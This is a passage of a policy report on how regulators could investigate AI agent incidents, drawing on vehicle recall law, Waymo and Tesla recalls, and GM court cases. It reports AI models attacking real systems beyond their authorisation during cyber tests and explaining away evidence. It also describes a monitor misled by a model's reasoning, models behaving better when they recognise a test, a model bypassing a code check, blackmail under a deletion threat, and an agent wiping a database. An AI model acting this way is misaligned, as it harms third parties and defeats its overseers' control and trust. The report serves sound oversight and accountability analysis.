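The basic tool is the counterfactual, a judgment about whether the harm would still have happened if one thing had been different. Tesla used one when it told ODI how many of the crashes in poor visibility its updated software might have affected. The alternative has to be precise, because a warning five seconds before impact might have saved a driver when a warning one second before would not have. Either judgment involves a guess about how the driver would have reacted.

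Several causes of one crash can pass this test, so their shares needn't add up to 100%. Suppose attentive drivers would have avoided 80 of 100 crashes, and a better attention monitor would have prevented 50. The total is 130 because the monitor works by making drivers attentive, so the 50 crashes it would prevent are also among the 80. A regulator needs to know which change would prevent the most harm and who can make it. The driver's percentage of the fault may be useful in a lawsuit, where a jury has to divide the damages.

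Investigators can also simulate the scene with one thing changed. For a car, they must simulate the road, the sensors and other people's reactions, while for an agent they can rerun the model itself from a saved record. Comparing software versions is simpler, but a new version often changes several things at once, and the people using it may change too.

It also helps to distinguish the event that set off an incident from the conditions that made it likely. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors, such as training and scaffolding, make an agent prone to fail. Contextual factors, such as a malicious web page or an unclear task, trigger the failure. Cognitive errors are the agent's visible mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, choosing an action or carrying it out. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term "cognitive" doesn't imply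 a humanlike mind.

If a web page tricks an agent into disclosing private data, blocking that page prevents the same attack, while filtering what the agent reads may prevent others. In the Waymo incident of 12 January, the remote assistant's wrong answer set the car moving, but the design made this possible by letting a single answer decide whether the car moved.

### Anthropic's two explanations

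On 30 July 2026 the developer Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. On this account, the models attacked real systems because people had given them false information.

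Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised that judgement and added a fourth incident, from January. The assessment still calls the configuration error the "proximate cause", but it also faults the models for recklessness in pursuing the task and for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

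The models' conduct varied. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library while describing the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, and acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real. An internal research model attacked a third party after its assigned target shut down, then stopped when it recognised a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident and tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error made the command fail. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run.

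To find out what had caused these actions, Anthropic went back to points in the first three incidents, changed the model's input text and reran the model many times.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | Added signs that the internet was real | At one point, it acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but continued about as often |
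| **Mythos 5** | Stated outright that the connection was live | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
| **Mythos 5** | Reminded it which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| **Internal model** | Let it end the task if the environment had failed | It gave up in every run within four turns of losing its target |
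| **Opus 4.7** | Added a record showing that the company was real | It acted against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| **Opus 4.7** | Added a notice forbidding access | The share fell to 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |

Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation explains little of its behaviour. Its behaviour depended on whether the attack seemed authorised, and the original instructions had set no limits on where to look. Ambiguous evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. The model could evidently recognise this evidence, but during the incident it clearly identified such signs after only 1% of its actions.

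These experiments have limits. The record already contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it. Another Claude model supplied some of the simulated responses, AI graders classified many of the results, and Anthropic was investigating its own product. Still, comparing edited and unedited records provides much stronger evidence than reading the original logs alone.

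When Anthropic reran the moment at which the internal model had stopped by itself, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run may have been lucky. This weakens Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. Anthropic had made that suggestion because the internal model, the newest of the three, had stopped.

### Who would have to change what

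The explanations point to different people. Most of the remedies below come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company published between its two accounts. The need for a way out of the task follows from the later experiments.

| What went wrong | Who can change it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **The test environment was open** | The testing partner and Anthropic | Check before every test that the environment is sealed, and monitor the run live |
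| **The instructions made a false claim and set no limits** | Whoever writes them | Tell the model what it must not do instead of telling it what is impossible |
| **The task became impossible** | Whoever designs and runs the test | Confirm that the task has a solution, and give the model a working way to stop |
| **The model explained away evidence and carried on** | Anthropic | Correct flawed training tasks and train the model to accept that it is blocked |
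| **Tests before release missed the behaviour** | Anthropic | Add long, ambiguous and impossible tasks |

The configuration error is not the whole explanation. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. This kind of behaviour can therefore occur without an accidental connection, so sealing test environments is not enough to prevent it. That matters to any deployer whose agents need the internet to do their work.

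Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack and the released products have extra safeguards. This is plausible for attacks on other companies. But when Mythos 5 was given simulated coding tasks outside cybersecurity that it couldn't finish without crossing a boundary, it tried to cross the boundary about 60% of the time. Nobody knows how often real users set such tasks.

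The terms "proximate cause" and "root cause" can confuse people. Anthropic uses "proximate cause" for the configuration error, while Ezell and colleagues treat an agent's cognitive errors as the causes closest to an incident. An official report could avoid the dispute by naming each cause, the evidence for it and the party that can remove it.

### Tracing a fault back to training

Anthropic found no single root cause in its training of Mythos 5, but found a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model, and the training for one included a few legitimately blocked tasks that earned a reward only if the model accepted failure. Anthropic had weak evidence that such training made models lazy, and its employees found the version without it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, even though it did slightly worse on safety tests.

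Anthropic now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. It resumed training from a copy of the model saved midway through, using a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, the new version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both had started from 5.2. The comparison covers only 12 test scenarios, but it is close to a controlled experiment on the cause because both versions started from the same point.

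METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to be able to interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it also recommends retraining the model without some of its training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Retraining would be the most direct way to test whether that data caused the behaviour. It could be very expensive for a leading model, so a regulator would probably reserve it for severe incidents and start from a saved copy of the model, as Anthropic did.

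### When a newer version behaves better

To compare versions, Anthropic built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But the older Opus 4.7 did so in only 22% of runs, so the results look more like one unusually bad version than steady improvement from version to version.

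The result also depends on which incident is replayed. When Anthropic had other models take the next step from saved points in the incidents, Opus 5 always declined to proceed from the Mythos 5 record and almost never declined from the internal model's record. A regulator that used only one of these records could have declared Opus 5 either fixed or no better, depending on which one it chose.

An agent may also behave differently when it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they stated in their reasoning that the environment was fake, which it was. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about why newer models behaved better in the institute's scenario. The models may have been better trained, or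 they may have recognised that they were being tested. An investigator of agents has to consider the second possibility, which ODI could ignore because cars don't recognise a test track and drive more carefully on it. Monitoring the new version in real use would help, since good behaviour that depends on recognising a test should be less common there.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved one model working alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how many OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board in the breach of Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported. Researchers are developing software that uses records of such actions to identify which agent and which step caused a failure,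 a task they call failure attribution.

Papers on agent failures define the "responsible" step differently. Suppose an agent misreads a file at step 3, takes a live database for a test copy, and deletes it at step 12. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure, which is step 3. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. That is step 12, because the agent could still have checked the database at step 11. Identifying step 3 helps the developer correct how the agent reads files, and identifying step 12 shows where a request for approval would have helped.

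More than one step can also pass the counterfactual test. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges this, but its method still aims to find one decisive step. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. This suits official investigations better, because two companies may each run one of the agents.

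*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the two measures researchers usually use to score these methods. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which the method finds the exact step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it finds the right agent, which is easier. In a 30-step run with three equally active agents, a random guess has a one in three chance of naming the right agent but a one in 30 chance of naming the right step. A supplier that advertises only its agent accuracy may be hiding how rarely its method finds the actual error.

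The datasets are small and the tasks mostly ordinary. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a dataset of 184 failed runs from two systems built on GPT-4o, with the decisive step labelled in each run. With so few cases, a method that is right half the time has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. Every run in the dataset failed, so it can't be used to measure how often a method would find fault with a harmless run. AgenTracer, a specialised model, was trained on a larger set of about 2,500 labelled failures.

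According to *DCFA*, methods that ask a language model to find the fault are particularly weak on long records, and Mythos 5's run had nearly 1,900 actions. Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, attributes part of the difficulty to repetitive and irrelevant log entries. Zhu's method scores each step without generating text. On the Who&When benchmark, it found the faulty step more accurately than the language models did and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. That would make it useful for screening thousands of reports, but a score doesn't explain why a step was wrong. Drawing on experience as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, Palcuie (2026) writes in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that language models are excellent at reading logs but still struggle to distinguish causes from coincidences.

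Investigators could use these methods to choose a few suspicious steps and then rerun the agent from each one. The figures below are invented, and they add an ambiguous message from the user to the database example:

| Point from which investigators rerun the agent | Runs that end in deletion |
|---|---|
| **Before it reads the file** | 2% |
| **After it misreads the file** | 35% |
| **After the user asks for "a clean start"** | 60% |
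| **After it issues the command to delete** | 100% |

The misreading raised the risk by 33 percentage points, the user's message by 25 and the agent's final decision by 40. These increases are not shares of blame, because the message might have been harmless if the agent had read the file correctly. But a search for one decisive step would have missed most of the increase in risk.

### What a model's explanation is worth

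A driver who says after a crash that they were watching the road may be honest, mistaken or lying, so an investigator checks when they braked. A model's written reasoning also needs to be checked against what the model did, even though the model wrote it during the event. Anthropic still trusts reading this reasoning and questioning the model afterwards more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting what the model writes.

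A model's answers about its own actions can change with the question. Opus 4.7 claimed to have authorisation in 75% of the answers Anthropic collected, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question included a promise that its operators would not read the reply. At least some of these answers can't be reliable reports of what led to the actions.

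Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. For 19% of the actions in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the tools' output contained some indication that the environment was real. This might mean that the model had a doubt that was missing from its written reasoning. But the tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence.

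Explanations are most useful for suggesting what to test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models' motives, distinguishes a mistake, in which the model causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly violates the user's intent. The difference affects the remedy. Requiring approval for destructive commands may be enough for a confused model, but one deliberately evading control may look for a way around the requirement.

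The essay describes a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, on a small coding job. An automatic check blocked the work because the existing code was full of errors, and in 13% of runs the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check. Its reasoning mentioned that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. If the model was avoiding effort, it should have bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it was also trying to deceive its user, it should have chosen a narrower review of its work after cheating, and it never did. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, and added that the model might have recognised that it was being tested or misunderstood the test.

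The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, a model threatened with deletion blackmailed people in 86% of runs, but in only 18% after researchers removed an instruction to consider its ability to pursue its goals. Much of the behaviour that had seemed to show a drive for self-preservation therefore depended on one line of the instructions. These cases justify caution about inferring motives, but they don't show that future incidents will also be innocent. A harmful action may need a remedy whatever the motive.

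A persuasive explanation can also mislead whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions Mythos 5 took during its incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. Investigators, whether people or software, should therefore assess an agent's actions before reading its stated reasons for them.

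## Deciding whether a behaviour is a defect

Waymo's engineers learned why some of its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, but knowing the cause doesn't settle whether a company must recall its product. US law requires a recall only for a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and Congress did not define "unreasonable". Senator Warren Magnuson, who chaired the Senate committee behind the 1966 law, said the word was included in the hope that people would apply some common sense. The courts worked out most of the test in the 1970s, in disputes over wheels and carburettors, and NHTSA now applies it to software.

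### How many failures are enough

The leading case is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), in which the D.C. Circuit became the first federal appeals court to interpret the recall provisions. General Motors (GM) had fitted a type of wheel to about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years, and some of the wheels broke. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with heavy campers. It argued that a part is defective only if it fails when owners follow the manual. The government argued that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever their cause.

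The court rejected both positions. Under its test, a vehicle or part is defective if it fails a "significant number" of times in normal operation. Normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but failures from age and wear don't count. GM could not plausibly claim that all overloading was unforeseeable, because its lawyer had said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". But the court said GM did not have to foresee an owner loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds, even if a handful of people did so.

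A "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial, and it will not normally be a large percentage of the parts produced. Whether a number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and how important the part is to safety. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 broken wheels, and a statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 by contacting everyone known to have reported a failure. GM had fitted 810,000 of these wheels, so even the higher figure is fewer than one in 500, but the court accepted it as significant.

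The government did not have to explain why the wheels had broken. Once it had shown enough failures that age and wear could not explain, GM had to prove that unforeseeable abuse was responsible. Some of the trucks had carried far more than their rated loads, so the court sent the case back for a trial on that point.

This division of the work would suit AI agents well. The developer usually has the best evidence of how people used its agent, and the cause of a failure may remain unclear even after a thorough investigation. A regulator that had to find the cause first might never be able to declare a defect.

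### When a risk is unreasonable

Two years later GM conceded that some of its carburettors were defective but denied that they posed an unreasonable risk. A badly fitted plug could come loose and spill petrol onto the engine, and at least 665 cars had caught fire. GM predicted no more than three further injuries, because most failures had already happened and fewer cars were still in use. The D.C. Circuit held in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonable when the fault was so dangerous and GM admitted that more fires would follow. Accepting GM's argument would also have rewarded manufacturers for delaying a recall until most of the harm was done.

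Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02 (NHTSA, 2016) draws on these cases to explain how NHTSA applies the test to automated technology. NHTSA has generally used past failures to decide whether a defect exists, but it judges whether the risk is unreasonable by the harm it expects. Some defects, such as those that cause a fire or a loss of control, can pose an unreasonable risk however few injuries NHTSA expects. NHTSA also maintains that a software hazard with a known root cause is a defect even if the software has never failed in use. By that reasoning, a regulator of agents could have treated EchoLeak, the weakness in Microsoft's Copilot, as a defect as soon as researchers reported it.

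The bulletin also extends the 1975 ruling on foreseeable misuse to electronics. For example, drivers may get out of a car that isn't in park because its electronic gear selector gives them no physical cue. If the car neither warns them effectively nor stops itself from moving, the design may pose an unreasonable risk. NHTSA said that driving systems may pose the same kind of risk if they don't account for inattentive drivers, seven years before Tesla recalled Autopilot over its weak checks on driver attention. A failure to provide secure updates can also be a defect if it makes the vehicle unsafe.

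### Every copy has the fault

A carmaker that recalls vehicles for badly welded parts might estimate that 2% of them have the fault. Waymo enters 100% in its software recall reports because every car runs the same program. In the same reports, it says the behaviour occurs only "in certain circumstances" or "in certain instances".

This makes the number of failures harder to interpret. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a single event, in which an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. Four days later Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. One wheel failure among that many cars would look trivial, but here the useful denominator is the number of floods encountered, because most of the other 3,790 cars had probably never met a flood on a fast road and so had not shown that they could handle one.

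NHTSA's position on known causes is also awkward to apply to software, because large programs contain many known faults, most of them harmless. If a known cause is enough to establish a defect, investigators have to rely almost entirely on whether the risk is unreasonable to separate the faults that matter from the harmless ones.

Mechanical parts often come with a standard for judging them. GM's loose plugs were defective because workers had not fitted them the way GM required. A car's software is normally an exact copy of the original program, but the car can still drive into a flood. In a July 2026 letter to developers about robotaxis that obstruct emergency crews, NHTSA administrator Morrison called the cars' inability to respond properly a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate. To find such a fault, an investigator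 has to compare the car's behaviour with a standard outside the program.

### Safer than a human driver

Waymo often compares its cars with human drivers. Its spokesperson said the November update had made the cars better than human drivers (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). A year later, when asked about another recall, Waymo said its data confirmed it was making roads safer (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026).

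The legal case for this standard is good. The Safety Act is meant to reduce accidents and injuries, and a regulator that kept safer cars off the road would increase both. The 1975 court read "unreasonable" as requiring a balance of safety against cost, and said that manufacturers don't have to build parts that never fail. It also considered the failure rates of comparable parts relevant, and the closest comparison for a robotaxi's software is arguably the human driver it replaces. Without a comparison of this kind, a regulator could call any crash proof of a defect.

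A robotaxi fleet can be safer on average than human drivers and still have a defect. Suppose that human drivers would injure 100 people over the distance the fleet drives in a year. The fleet injures 20, five of them because of one fault. Taking the fleet off the road for a year would lead to 80 more injuries if people drove the same distance instead. Correcting the fault would prevent five. The fleet's better average is therefore a strong reason not to ban it, but doesn't justify leaving the fault in place.

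The average matters more when the correction causes harm of its own. If the only way to remove the fault made the cars brake more abruptly everywhere, and this injured six more people, the correction would do more harm than good. Unexpected hard braking by vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, led to four rear-end collisions and three injuries, and NHTSA closed its investigation after a recall. A company that objects to a correction on these grounds should have to estimate the harm by comparing its software before and after the change, rather than comparing its software with human drivers.

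A narrower version compares robotaxis with human drivers in the same situation, such as an encounter with a stopped school bus. This is fairer, but it sets a low standard where bad driving is common. If one driver in 50 illegally passes the bus, a robotaxi that does so once in 60 encounters is better than average but still endangers children.

### Breaking a rule that every driver must obey

The other standard is whether the car broke traffic law. Investigators can apply it using only a record of what happened, without mileage data or a human benchmark. Lawmakers have already weighed the delay caused by a stopped school bus against the danger to children, so a company can't use its own statistics to argue for a different tradeoff. Other people also rely on the rules. A child crossing to a bus expects every car to wait, including one whose sensors are good enough to avoid hitting her.

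Violations also predict future behaviour better for software than for people. A person who illegally passes a bus may have been distracted that morning, but software that does so will probably do it again in similar conditions, in any car that runs it. The law on defects is meant to prevent this kind of future risk.

NHTSA has used this standard alongside a broader one. In a December 2025 letter to Waymo, it expressed concern about "unexpected driving behaviors" as well as violations of the law on school buses. It also asked whether Waymo believed its approach complied with every such law, and on what basis. In the letter about emergency crews, Morrison pointed out that human drivers who obstruct them face fines and even jail. But according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), NHTSA had not opened an investigation into the problem, and it was unclear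 how it would punish a company for the same conduct.

Traffic law is both too strict and too lenient to be a complete test of defects. A car that crosses a solid line to get around a fallen tree has done nothing dangerous if the road is clear. A car can also be dangerous without breaking an obvious rule, as the Zoox recall suggests. Under the Safety Act, a defect must pose an unreasonable risk, so a traffic violation is strong evidence of a defect but doesn't replace that test.

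### What recent recalls follow

Four of Waymo's recall reports give enough detail to compare the two standards:

| Recall | Vehicles | Events in the report | Traffic rule broken | Comparison with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gates and chains, May 2025** | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | None named | Waymo discussed "comparative risk" with NHTSA |
| **School buses, December 2025** | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Stopping for school buses | Waymo's board reviewed how often people pass buses illegally |
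| **Flooded roads, May 2026** | 3,791 | One, with an empty car | None named | None |
| **Freeway construction zones, July 2026** | 3,871 | At least 13 entries | Driving past closure signs and between cones | None |

Waymo issued a recall in both cases where it considered comparative risk. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo recalled the software whose vehicles hit gates and chains in order to meet its reporting obligations. That reason doesn't show whether Waymo thought the risk was unreasonable. In the school bus case, NHTSA's published report shows that Waymo decided to send out the correction on the day it began analysing the comparative risk, without waiting for the result.

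Traffic law explains more of the recalls, but not all. The reports on gates and floods don't mention a violation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the entries into construction zones partly to software that was "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other freeway hazards, which implies a judgement about what a good driver would have done. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Both behaviours are matters of law and of ordinary competence.

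An earlier NHTSA letter about the gates and chains contains a standard that fits all these cases better. The agency wrote that several cars had hit clearly visible objects "that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". A competent driver stops for school buses, stays out of deep water and doesn't brake hard without a reason. Such a driver is better than average and has enough judgement to cross a solid line to get around a fallen tree.

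The recalls are weaker evidence than court decisions would be. Waymo filed them itself, and a recall may cost less than a dispute with the regulator when the company owns every car and can update it remotely. A company facing an expensive correction might well insist on a comparison with human drivers.

### Four standards for an agent

Judging an agent's behaviour also requires a standard from outside the program. Four plausible sources are the developer's published rules, the deployer's instructions, the law and the conduct of a competent human worker.

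Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. A developer can't easily deny that breaking its own rules is a failure, just as GM could not defend plugs that fell short of its own assembly standards. But the developer also decides how demanding the rules are, so if they were the only standard, it could avoid defects by promising less. GM tried something similar when it relied on the weight limits in its manual, but the court refused to define normal use by those limits.

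The deployer's instructions are more specific. Replit's agent deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, so we can call that a failure without a theory of good behaviour. But many instructions are much less clear, and some are bad. An agent that follows a reckless instruction exactly may still do harm that its developer should have prevented.

The law is a useful standard for agents, as it is for cars, because it applies to everyone and no company can rewrite it. By this standard, an agent that breaks into a government portal is defective. But much bad agent behaviour is legal, and laws written for people often depend on intent, which is hard to establish for a model.

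The standard of a competent human worker resembles NHTSA's standard of a competent driver. It works best in occupations with settled habits. For example, a good accountant keeps receipts, and a good database administrator makes a backup before deleting anything. It works less well when an agent does something no person does, such as answering 10,000 customers at once. Expert witnesses would probably disagree about many cases, as they already do in professional negligence lawsuits.

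### One deleted database

Suppose a company that hosts online shops gives its customers an agent. One shop owner writes, "Clear out the old data so we can start fresh on Monday." The owner means some trial orders. The agent, which has technical permission to delete data, deletes the whole database, including four years of real sales, and there is no backup. The developer's published rules require the model, when a request is unclear, to check before doing anything irreversible. The hosting company's standing instructions are to complete requests without asking questions.

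| Standard | Did the agent fail? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's rules** | Yes, because it did not check | Rules that only told it to follow instructions |
| **Deployer's instructions** | No, because it was told not to ask | An instruction never to delete sales records |
| **Law** | Probably not, because the owner had the right to delete the data and asked for a deletion | A legal duty to keep the records, for example for tax |
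| **Competent human worker** | Yes, because a careful administrator would have asked or made a copy first | A clear order to delete everything, repeated after a warning |

The standard of what a competent worker would do gives the best answer here. Judging the agent by the deployer's instructions would excuse it because somebody else had told it to be careless, and the law would treat the loss as the owner's decision. The developer's rules lead to the right result, but only because this developer happened to write a good rule. A regulator should therefore use the competent worker as its main standard and hold developers to their own rules where those are stricter. The deployer's instructions still matter when deciding who has to change what.

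One failure isn't enough to establish a defect, so the regulator would have to find out how often the agent does this. It could rerun the saved case many times. If the agent deletes everything in 3% of the reruns and receives 1,000 similarly vague requests a month, it will destroy about 30 databases a month. That is a significant number under any reading of the 1975 case, since the owners can't get their data back.

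Vague requests are common and foreseeable, as overloaded trucks are, so saying that the shop owner should have written more clearly would be a weak defence. The hosting company's ban on questions is also foreseeable, because businesses don't like to bother their customers. The developer would have a good defence if the owner had confirmed the deletion after a specific warning, or had deliberately disabled the backups to see what would happen. Under the court's approach, the developer would have to prove this from its logs.

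A general warning that agents sometimes delete files should not be enough either. In 1969 GM sent truck owners two letters about the dangers of overloading, and the court held that the letters did not excuse GM from notifying owners of a defect. In them, GM had blamed certain kinds of use without admitting that anything might be wrong with the wheels.

In the same case, the court observed that a part could be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because people use them differently. A model that deletes databases might likewise be defective when it runs unattended with permission to delete them, and acceptable when a person has to approve each deletion. Although every copy of the model has the same tendency, a regulator could limit its finding to the deployments where that tendency is dangerous.

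### When nobody agrees what the agent should have done

Critics of a defect regime for agents can object that people do not agree on how an open-ended agent should behave. They agree that a wheel should not collapse and that a car should not hit a gate, but they disagree about how much initiative an assistant should take, how blunt its advice should be, and when it should refuse. If a regulator punished agents for acting on unclear requests, agents might ask for approval of everything, and users would then approve the agents' requests without reading them. The regulator might also impose its own taste on products that people use for very different purposes.

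In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government relied on circumstantial evidence that GM's X-cars had performed badly. The court called this "starkly different" from the earlier cases, in which broken wheels and steering parts were plain signs of a defect. Many complaints about agents would resemble the 1988 case, because nothing is visibly broken and the parties dispute whether the product failed.

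A regulator can define defects without defining good behaviour in general. NHTSA has investigated particular behaviours, such as passing stopped school buses, without ever writing a full account of correct driving. It also treats a few consequences, such as fire and loss of control, as serious enough in themselves. For agents, a regulator could treat the events on the five-day reporting list proposed earlier, such as disabling monitoring, the same way, with two changes. Deleting data would count only if the loss was irreversible and no clear instruction called for it, and the regulator would add false reports that work is finished.

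People who disagree about what else an agent should do can agree that it should do none of these. A regulator could also set different thresholds for different classes. One confirmed case of an agent disabling its monitoring might justify a defect finding if tests show that the agent would do it again. False reports of finished work range from trivial to disastrous, so a regulator could require a significant number of them before finding a defect.

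A law would also have to specify which harms count. The Safety Act protects people from accidents, injury and death, and a deleted database usually causes none of these. Copying its definition would exclude most of the harms agents have caused so far.

Narrow classes leave some disputes unresolved. The shop's agent had technical permission to delete the database, so a rule that covered only exceeding permissions would not apply, and lawyers could argue over what makes an instruction "clear". These classes also omit harm that involves no forbidden action. When OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, the model did not exceed its permissions, but it may have encouraged some people in bad decisions. In such cases, a regulator would have to compare the model with a competent worker instead, such as a responsible adviser, and accept that its findings would be easier to dispute.

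## Recalling software and checking that the fix works

A company can often correct a software defect in every copy within weeks, which General Motors could not have done with its truck wheels. Finding out whether the correction works can take much longer. In June 2026, Waymo recalled robotaxis that had driven into freeway construction zones and updated all of them by the end of the month. In November, it recalled its whole fleet because cars were entering closed freeway lanes.

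### What a company has to file

Waymo's recent recall reports met the five-working-day deadline if the count starts when its Safety Board decides on a recall. The board decided on 24 April 2026 to recall cars that might drive onto flooded roads, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) dates Waymo's report 1 May, five working days later. The board decided on the construction zone recall on 8 June, and NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) dates that report 12 June. But another Waymo committee had started meeting about construction zones on 20 April. If NHTSA concluded that Waymo should have recognised a defect that day, the report would have been more than six weeks late.

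The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo gave no cause there for the recalls over gates, floods or construction zones, though it partly explained the construction-zone fault under another heading. A regulator for AI agents could accept "unknown" in a first report, to avoid delaying the warning, and set a date for a full explanation. NHTSA already does something similar for remedies. It marked Waymo's flood report "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended one.

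Companies must also write to owners, but remote updates have created an exception. Tesla (2025) told NHTSA that it would send no letters about 25 recalled cars, because all of them had installed the corrected software before the 60-day deadline for notifying owners. Tesla reads the Safety Act as requiring no letter once a car has its remedy. Skipping the letter does little harm when the owner has nothing left to do, but it would be a bad rule for agents, because a customer whose agent has been sending out confidential files may still have to change passwords and warn clients after the developer has corrected the fault.

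After a recall, the company must file progress reports. The older minimum was six quarters of reports, but in its letters to Waymo, NHTSA cites a law that requires eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. The first is due after the quarter in which the company notifies purchasers. Waymo owns its cars and says it has nobody to notify, so it is unclear when its reports would begin.

Recall progress reports show that software is much easier to deliver than parts. By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars in its Autopilot recall, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Over the same eight quarters, it had dealt with only 147 of 194 cars that had the wrong driver's air bag, or 76%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V743* (2026). But these reports count cars that have received the remedy, so the Autopilot figure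 would be the same if the update didn't work.

For an agent, the equivalent figure would be the share of tasks still running on the faulty version. A count of customers would be less useful, because one large customer that has postponed the change may account for most of the remaining risk.

### Repairing first and declaring the defect later

NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in May 2024 after the company's robotaxis hit gates and chains. Waymo had already identified the problem internally as "an area for improvement" and was working on it. It installed the corrected software between 7 November and 26 December, and the last of the 16 collisions happened during the rollout, on 11 December. According to the report NHTSA published, Waymo's board did not decide on a recall until 1 May 2025, four months after the last car had received the fix.

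Excess voltage in some Tesla cars could damage a power steering circuit board and leave the driver to turn the wheel without assistance. The Chinese news outlet 界面新闻's *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026) reports that Tesla began sending out a software fix in October 2023 but did not recall the cars until February 2025. NHTSA's investigation covered about 376,000 cars, according to Quartz (2026). The agency closed it in June 2026 because complaints had fallen clearly after the update, though it said it would keep monitoring the remedy. The fall in complaints is better evidence that the fix works than a count of installations, since complaints measure what happened to drivers.

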